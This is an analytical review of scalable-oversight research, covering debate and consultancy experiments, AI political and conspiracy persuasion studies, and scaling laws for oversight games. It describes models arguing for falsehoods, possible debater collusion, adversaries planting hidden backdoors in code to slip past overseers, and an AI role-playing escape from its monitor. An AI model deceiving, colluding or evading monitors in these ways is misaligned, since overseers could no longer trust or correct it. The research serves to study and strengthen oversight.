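| What made the advisers stronger | Judges | Accuracy with two opposed advisers | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people in place of GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% → 84% | 80% → 74% |
| Selecting the most persuasive argument (Khan and colleagues) | Models | Rises | Falls |
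| Training to win (Arnesen and colleagues) | Model | Up 4 points | No trend |
| Training for reward (Wen and colleagues) | People | Not tested | Down 7 to 16 points |

The evidence that debate gets better as debaters improve therefore comes mainly from model judges. The only evidence from human judges is one comparison between two very different kinds of adviser.

### Why an opponent can change the direction of the curve

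Some of the difference between consultancy and debate is plain arithmetic. Suppose a judge believes a share *a* of the consultants who argue for the true answer and a share *b* of those who argue for the false one. With half of each,

accuracy = 1/2 × a + 1/2 × (1 − b) = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. Now let w be the share of all consultants the judge believes, which is (a + b)/2. When w is above one half, the difference is largest if the judge believes every honest consultant, and this gives

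accuracy ≤ 3/2 − w

Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who believes 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate of agreement, its accuracy had to be below 60%, whatever the consultants said.

Below that ceiling, accuracy can stay level as consultants improve. Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge partly to stop it from agreeing too readily. As the consultants trained, the share of them that the judge believed rose from 36% to 50%. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, belief in honest consultants must have risen from 54% to 68% and belief in dishonest ones from 18% to 32%. These equal gains would explain the flat accuracy curve. When accuracy does fall under consultancy, the fall therefore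 depends partly on the judge.

Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge has to reject one of the two debaters. Equally skilled debaters each win half the time on average, however persuasive they are. The judge's accuracy is how often the debater with the true answer wins, so it rises with persuasiveness only if the extra skill helps that debater more.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive. Stronger debaters relied more on long, genuine quotations, and a story usually contains more of these supporting the true answer. Model judges did worse when the advisers could only argue, and better when they could only quote. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell which was real. The rise in accuracy may therefore depend on having evidence that the judge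 can trust.

Refutation seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects by giving the same judge different amounts of information:

| What the judge model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants side by side, neither able to answer the other | 75% |
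| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing both sides. Judges were as accurate after a single round, which left no room for replies, as after longer debates. But training with an opponent changed how the advisers argued. Debaters came to quote nearly twice as many words in their speeches, while consultants quoted fewer and repeated them more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had never trained against, much more reliably than the consultants' did.

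In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral and other questions without a known correct answer. A model judge rated them more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. If the honest side's advantage in debate comes from believing a claim rather than from the claim being true, a falsehood that both debaters believe could win more often as they become more skilled.

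### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges have no reason to prefer either answer to a question about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite sources.

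| Human judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

We can calculate the two shares in the formula from the breakdown by consultant. Judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who argued for the right answer and 63% of those who argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when their consultant argued for the wrong one.

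Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the 4.7-point advantage could easily be due to chance. A test of the difference between the two groups was also inconclusive, so it is too early to say that debate works better for one group than the other.

Model judges reached similar accuracy after debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, and 78.5% when it imitated a human participant whose background and beliefs had been given to both it and the debaters. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so those results don't show whether debate helps people with strong opinions about climate.

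Some of the researchers who studied moral debates ran an experiment with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no detectable effect (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

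Debates produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but the final figure of 57.6% cannot be confidently distinguished from guessing, because the reported percentages suggest there were only 92 judges. Accuracy also started unusually low, and would have moved back towards 50% if the judges had simply guessed again. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate brought no further improvement.

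Neither study varied how persuasive the advisers were, so each adds only one data point and can't show a trend. We can't join these points into a curve either, because the questions, judges and advisers all differ.

### Current models as judges

Results with recent model judges are mixed. In the same 2026 experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

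Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes the difference. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The table shows the gains from debate over a proposer arguing alone, measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

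| Advisers | Judge | Problems the advisers solve alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first three rows are programming problems and the last two are logic puzzles. Among the programming pairs, the one with the widest gap in problem-solving gained nothing. The results better fit a narrower condition: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. There were only five pairs, and the two parts of the condition always held or failed together, so the results don't show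 which part matters more.

As in Arnesen and colleagues' study, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit. Competition may not be the best way to use a second adviser. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having two models work through their disagreement together beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weaker model judges.

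### Objections to debate

A dishonest debater might win with an argument too long to check. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to examine ten. A judge who picks steps at random has a 5% chance of examining the wrong one. The opponent is supposed to point out the mistake, but may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the mistake is. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models could learn to exploit it. Their debates had only two rounds, and Khan and colleagues' had three, so neither study tested the problem properly.

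The main reply to such arguments is theoretical. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a form of debate designed to stop them from winning. Elasky and colleagues note that their own, simpler format does not test it. Proofs about debate also tend to assume that the checking procedure is reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for mistakes by the human checker, but its guarantees require knowing how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry out a check wrongly, and both rates have to be measured in experiments.

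Michael and colleagues reply more modestly that a judge who can't follow an argument should at least remain unsure. That would limit the damage if people's confidence were a good guide to their accuracy. It was quite a good guide in Khan and colleagues' debates, where keeping only the judgements with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. But Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, and Rahman and colleagues also found overconfidence at high confidence levels on COVID-19 claims.

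The debaters might also collude, especially if they are copies of one model. They could both leave out a fact that neither wants the judge to know. The usual reply is that each debater earns its reward by beating the other, so a debater that stays quiet about its opponent's lie gives up a win. This incentive prevents collusion only if the debaters care more about winning than about whatever they would gain by cooperating.

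None of these experiments tested for deliberate collusion, but some show that models don't always compete as told. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend the false answer. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop the two sides from drifting towards a shared position. These lapses probably helped the judge or made the debate pointless. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training favoured honesty, and that debate might not work with deceptive models.

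Critics can also object that the knowledge gaps in these experiments are too small or of the wrong kind. A judge who hasn't read a story lacks a few thousand words of text, which an adviser can quote. A future overseer might be unable to follow the reasoning, which quoting the text would not fix. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in earlier reading experiments shrank when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that debate had mostly helped judges find evidence.

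Their own results partly answer this concern, since three weaker judges gained even though they could see the whole problem. The results also suggest that a wider gap between critic and judge may sometimes help, because a critic who is no better than the judge at spotting mistakes has little to offer. But the judge must still be able to check the criticism once the critic has pointed to the mistake. The experiments used problems whose solutions a computer can verify, and for such problems a critic can often give a concrete counterexample. Much of what an overseer would have to judge, such as whether a research plan is sound, cannot be tested this way.

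## Political opinions and the persuasiveness of larger models

Unlike the questions judges answered in the reading experiments, many political questions, such as whether the US should abolish the electoral college, don't have a right answer. Researchers who study political persuasion therefore usually measure how much people's opinions change. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the average rating among people who encountered a persuader minus the average in a comparison group.

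### Short messages from models of different sizes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested whether larger models persuade people more. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. Most of the 25,982 American participants read one of these, while the rest read a human-written message or none.

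A message from a model of average size (38 billion weights) moved people's opinions by 5.8 points. The effect rose by about 0.9 points each time model size doubled (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size), so going from one to two billion weights helped as much as going from 100 to 200 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, two leading models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

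The team also scored each message out of three, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, and size no longer predicted persuasiveness once the team adjusted for this score. The leading models already scored full marks, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that short messages were about as persuasive as they could get.

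However, a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so the prediction depends on whether coherence and staying on topic actually explain the larger models' advantage. The team warned that its evidence for this explanation was only correlational.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) next tested conversations. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. So even if there is a limit to how persuasive short messages can be, AI can persuade people more through conversation.

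| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
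| Tailoring the arguments to the listener | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so matching the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much computing power. Among commercial models, which differ in their later training, size had no reliable effect.

The reward model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This selection raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o.

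Most of the successful changes made the model state more facts, or at least more things that sounded like facts. The team counted 466,769 checkable claims. Across prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions.

An automatic fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people's opinions by 15.9 points and produced 22 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

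The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Why a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake

These results measure persuasion rather than error rates, so none of them is a robustness curve. Someone who moves 15 points towards supporting a housing policy may have learned something true about rents or believed an invented statistic. If the disagreement is about values, there may be no reference standard for counting errors. The accuracy of the chatbot's claims can't stand in for an error rate either, because it describes what the chatbot told people rather than what they ended up believing.

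To measure concept fidelity, a study needs a comparison group and statements known to be true or false. It also helps to assign persuaders at random to the true or the false side. Confidence matters too, because a person who goes from 55% to 95% sure of a falsehood gives the same wrong answer as before but will be harder to correct. Testing people again after some weeks would show whether the error lasts.

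Studies that test knowledge can be much more reassuring. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. According to AISI, whose researchers led the work, the chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost exactly as much as the search engine did. This held even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive. Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured both knowledge and confidence in an experiment with Californian voters before the November 2024 referendums. Compared with a traditional digital guide, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence.

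### Honest and dishonest persuaders

Those chatbots were not instructed to mislead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned human and LLM persuaders to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question in a ten-question quiz. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

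| Persuader | Accuracy without a persuader | With a truthful one | With a deceptive one | With half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The last column is the average of the two before it. Claude had a much larger effect than people in both directions, but average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with Claude. Only the deceptive persuader is an adversary in the sense used for robustness curves, and accuracy against it fell from 62.4% to 55.1%.

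The same figures show how honest a persuader must be to do more good than harm. If it argues for the truth a share h of the time, raising accuracy by t points, and otherwise lowers it by d points, then

change in accuracy = h × t − (1 − h) × d

This is positive when h is greater than d / (t + d). The threshold is 50% for the human persuaders, 55% for Claude and 68% for DeepSeek. Part of the reason is that people who already get 70% to 75% of the questions right can lose more accuracy than they can gain.

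Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. They complied noticeably less after questions where they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They apparently used questions they could answer themselves to judge how far to trust it on the others.

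People can't learn to distrust an unreliable assistant when they can't recognise its wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used two-option science and logic questions so counterintuitive that people got only 47% of them right unaided. Participants discussed five questions with a chatbot. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to rely 67% of the time on an assistant that had always been right, but only 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. An overseer who never learns the true answers would be in the same position as the participants without feedback.

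### Belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to political opinion but can still be fact-checked. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so increased belief nearly always reduced fidelity.

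| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguing against a false theory was not consistently more persuasive on average than arguing for it, although it produced more very large changes of mind. People's trust in AI rose more after the unrestricted GPT-4o had misled them than after it had argued against the theory.

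The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two thirds and left the other effect nearly unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 did this most of the time even without being told to be accurate, and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. So how well a capable model misleads people depends on whether its developer has trained it to refuse.

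However, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, chatbots that argued for a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A chatbot can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so checking an AI adviser's statements one at a time would miss some of this deception. Lying more also didn't make a chatbot more persuasive. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

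### Skilled human persuaders

If persuasiveness had a natural limit, one might expect the best human persuaders to be near it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

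| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the team limited it to their message length and typing speed, about 50 words every 90 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from supplying more material in the same time, not from arguing better sentence by sentence.

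Listeners were bad at noticing when that material was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is direct evidence of a weakness in human judgement, but the study didn't test which of the false claims people came to believe.

Campaign advertisements are an easier standard to beat. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of up to a minute. The chatbot typically wrote over 600 words, so the gap may reflect the length of the exchange as well as the quality of the arguments. An earlier study with older models found no clear difference between chatbots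 and advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le also found that the prompt asking for facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so a prompt that makes one model more persuasive may not do the same for another.

### Warnings, corrections and the passage of time

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced a persuasive chatbot's effect on attitudes by 48%, with no significant loss of general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take didn't detectably add to the protection.

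The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so the warning may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. In the formula above, a warning that halves both t and d halves the harm from a dishonest adviser and the benefit from an honest one. Corrections are more selective. When a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims made by the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy theory fell to 6 points below where it had started. But people received the correction straight away, and making it required knowing which claims were false.

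Persuasive effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with skilled persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. These figures are for political attitudes. As ethics required, Costello and colleagues corrected misled participants in the same session, so their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

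### A ceiling, or the wrong axis

The later results fit better with the view that model size was the wrong measure of an adversary's strength, whereas the early ones had supported the view that AI persuasion was close to a ceiling. Conversation, later training and a simple prompt all made models more persuasive, and each could have a larger effect than a tenfold increase in computing power. Newer models also changed belief in conspiracy theories more than GPT-4o had, although the participants came from separate samples.

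Persuasiveness may still level off at some higher point. People can read only so much in a quarter of an hour, so if persuasion depends on the number of claims they take in, writing faster will eventually stop helping. The average AI effect in the 2026 comparison was about 13 points, below the 15.9 points for the best combinations a year earlier. The issues and participants differed, so this is only weak evidence of a limit. Testing old and new models on the same issues, with conversations of several fixed lengths, would help show whether the limit comes from the models or the readers.

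Neither view is much help in judging fidelity at high adversary strength. The scaling studies compared many levels of persuader but measured opinions, while the studies with known answers compared only a few persuaders. Researchers could fill this gap with the reward model from the 2025 experiments. They could have it choose from 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies for a chatbot arguing for false answers, and count how many people end up believing those answers at each setting.

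## Oversight games between players of unequal ability

Researchers can set up oversight as a game with a winner and play it with many overseers and adversaries to see how the result depends on each. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with four games and 14 language models, ranging from a small Llama 3.2 model to a version of GPT-4o. In every game, the overseer tries to stop the adversary from getting away with something. The study measured how often the overseer wins, which matches concept fidelity more closely in some games than in others.

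### Two ratings for each model

Models played both roles, against one another and against copies of themselves. For each game, the team fitted two Elo ratings to a model's results, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model can be good at catching deception and bad at deceiving. If O is the overseer's rating and A the adversary's,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

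An overseer with the same Elo rating as its adversary wins 50% of the time. It wins 24% of the time when rated 200 points lower, 1/(1 + 10) or about 9% at 400 points lower, and 1% at 800 points lower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that such ratings can rise without limit, while win rates can't. Widening the gap from 800 to 1,200 points therefore lowers the overseer's win rate by less than one percentage point.

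Ratings from different contests aren't on a common scale, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that one can't simply subtract them. An overseer's rating in one game therefore can't be compared with an adversary's rating in another. The formula also assumes that two numbers are enough to predict the result between any two players. That assumption failed in Go, where an attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. Separate ratings for the two roles help, but they can't represent a trick that works on only one overseer.

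### From general ability to skill at a game

The team measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. This is also an Elo rating, so each model has a chat rating as well as its two ratings in every game. Engels and colleagues expected the game rating to depend on the chat rating g in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and the game rating stays flat at s.
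- Between g₁ and g₂, the game rating is s + α(g − g₁), a straight line with slope α.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and the rating is flat again.

The slope determines how much a gap in general ability matters in a particular game. If the overseer and adversary have the same line, with a slope of 0.5, a 400-point gap in chat rating becomes a 200-point gap in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

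The team tested the three-part line on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play against the other models' programs. Game ratings were flat for weak models, rose for better ones and levelled off once models had found the winning method. Some weaker models didn't fit the line well, perhaps because chat ratings partly reflect which answers people like.

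A game that anyone can solve completely is almost certain to have a ceiling, so this is an easy test. In the oversight games, the team used a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and lines with one or two flat parts. The criterion penalises extra parameters, so it adds a flat part only if the data support one.

### Results of the four games

In Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and try to identify one secret "Mafia" player, who removes a villager every night. During the day, the players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The overseers' and the Mafia player's ratings both rose with general ability, but the overseers' rose faster, so models improved faster at detecting than at deceiving. The study used only one mix of players, and other numbers or roles could change how fast each rating rises with ability. The win rate also depends on several group votes, so it doesn't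 measure how often any one model judged a suspect correctly.

Debate comes closest to measuring concept fidelity. The format resembles the experiments with human judges, but the overseer is a model judge and the adversaries are the debaters. Stronger judges did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The main results come from 20 questions about common misconceptions in the TruthfulQA dataset. Two other datasets gave similar results, and a fourth showed little change for judges or debaters.

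Stronger models may still be better at arguing for falsehoods despite the flat line, because a general gain in debating skill helps both sides and can cancel out, as Engels and colleagues expected. Like the earlier debate experiments, theirs didn't test for collusion.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds a hidden fault to a working program. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the adversary chose, and doesn't make the overseer suspicious. The adversary's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose. But the adversary's rating started much lower, and even the strongest adversaries didn't win much more than half their games against the weakest overseers.

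The steep line mostly reflects programming ability. More capable models more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. The line might therefore flatten once models can produce working faults nearly every time. The faults were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. Because the winning conditions include no penalty for false alarms, an overseer that flagged every program would win every game. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem in their debates about code by scoring both the acceptance of wrong solutions and the rejection of correct ones. Where debate helped, it made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

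Wargames is a role-play about a company close to building a very capable AI. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides after five rounds whether the escape succeeded. The monitor's rating rose with general ability, while the escaping AI's rating stayed mostly flat. A summary of an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, described both ratings as rising, with a much cleaner trend for the monitor. It is therefore uncertain how the escaping AI's rating changes with general ability. The reference standard is also weak because the outcome is whatever the narrator decides. A stock character, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the stories.

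### Nested oversight

An overseer far weaker than its target might do better with intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues count the whole process as a success only if every step succeeds, so with n steps

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

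where each p comes from the Elo formula. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail.

Suppose the target is 400 chat points above the trusted model, both lines have a slope of 1, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an adversary of equal general ability. If the trusted model oversees the target directly, the gap in ability cancels the advantage, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. If the trusted model instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the target, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%.

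| Overseer's advantage at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

Nesting helps only in games that already favour the overseer, and in this example it never helps much. Engels and colleagues prove that when both slopes are 1, one step is best if neither side has an advantage. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of general ability. In their simulations with larger gaps, nesting sometimes turned a probable failure into a probable success.

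They then used the lines fitted to the four games to predict success for a target 400 chat points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps:

| Game | Overseer's line | Adversary's line | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

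Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, so the outcome depends on the height of the lines as well as their slopes. If the adversary's line is completely flat, a model just above the trusted overseer is as hard to oversee as the final target, so intermediate steps can only lower the product.

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The team says random players almost never win the other games, which seems wrong for Mafia. If every vote removed a player at random, the villagers would win about 38% of games when the first vote comes before the first night, and 47% when it comes after. Both are well above the predicted 13.5%, so the prediction is either a poor extrapolation or a sign that a much stronger adversary can make the villagers' votes worse than random.

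### Assumptions behind the 400-point figures

The models' chat ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no pair in the experiments had a 400-point gap. The predictions extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side's rating levels off, although in the three-part line it eventually does. The predictions are too optimistic if overseers reach their ceiling first, and too pessimistic if adversaries do. According to the earlier summary, success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, nearly four times the tested range. In the final paper, Debate is an exception and stays near 50%.

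Chat ratings are also a doubtful measure of general ability. They depend on which answers people prefer, so a model could raise its rating by writing more pleasantly without getting better at finding faults in code. That would change the fitted slopes even if the relation between real ability and skill at the game stayed the same.

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when errors in a chain of models are positively associated, the chance that no model fails is at least the product of the individual success rates. If the two steps in the example always failed together, the chance of success would be 76% instead of 58%. But dependence can also lower the chance of success, because a model could pass its check with a small undetected flaw that makes it a worse overseer at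 the next step. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that errors might grow or shrink along a real chain.

A larger problem is that the calculation counts a win as successful oversight, which would require the overseen player to become trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. When the villagers win a game of Mafia, they have caught one deceptive player, but nothing in the game makes that player trustworthy. In practice, oversight would also have to work many times. Engels and colleagues point out that if it fails with probability p on each occasion, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after k occasions is (1 − p)^k. With a 1% failure rate, that chance falls to about half after 69 occasions.

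The adversaries were also following instructions to deceive, and models that have learned to deceive may behave differently. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on both kinds of model, and all except one based on a judge model did far worse on models trained to deceive than on models that were only prompted to. Part of the drop came from the kind of deception, since two detectors also did poorly when prompted models imitated one of the trained behaviours. Still, the result suggests that testing against prompted adversaries can make overseers look better than they are. Engels and colleagues would have preferred trained adversaries, but they couldn't retrain many of their models because they were proprietary.

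### When overseer and overseen make the same mistakes

An overseer that would have made the same mistake as the model it is checking will probably miss it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes, using a score that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

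If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so each would miss more than half of the other's mistakes. For questions with more options, the score counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

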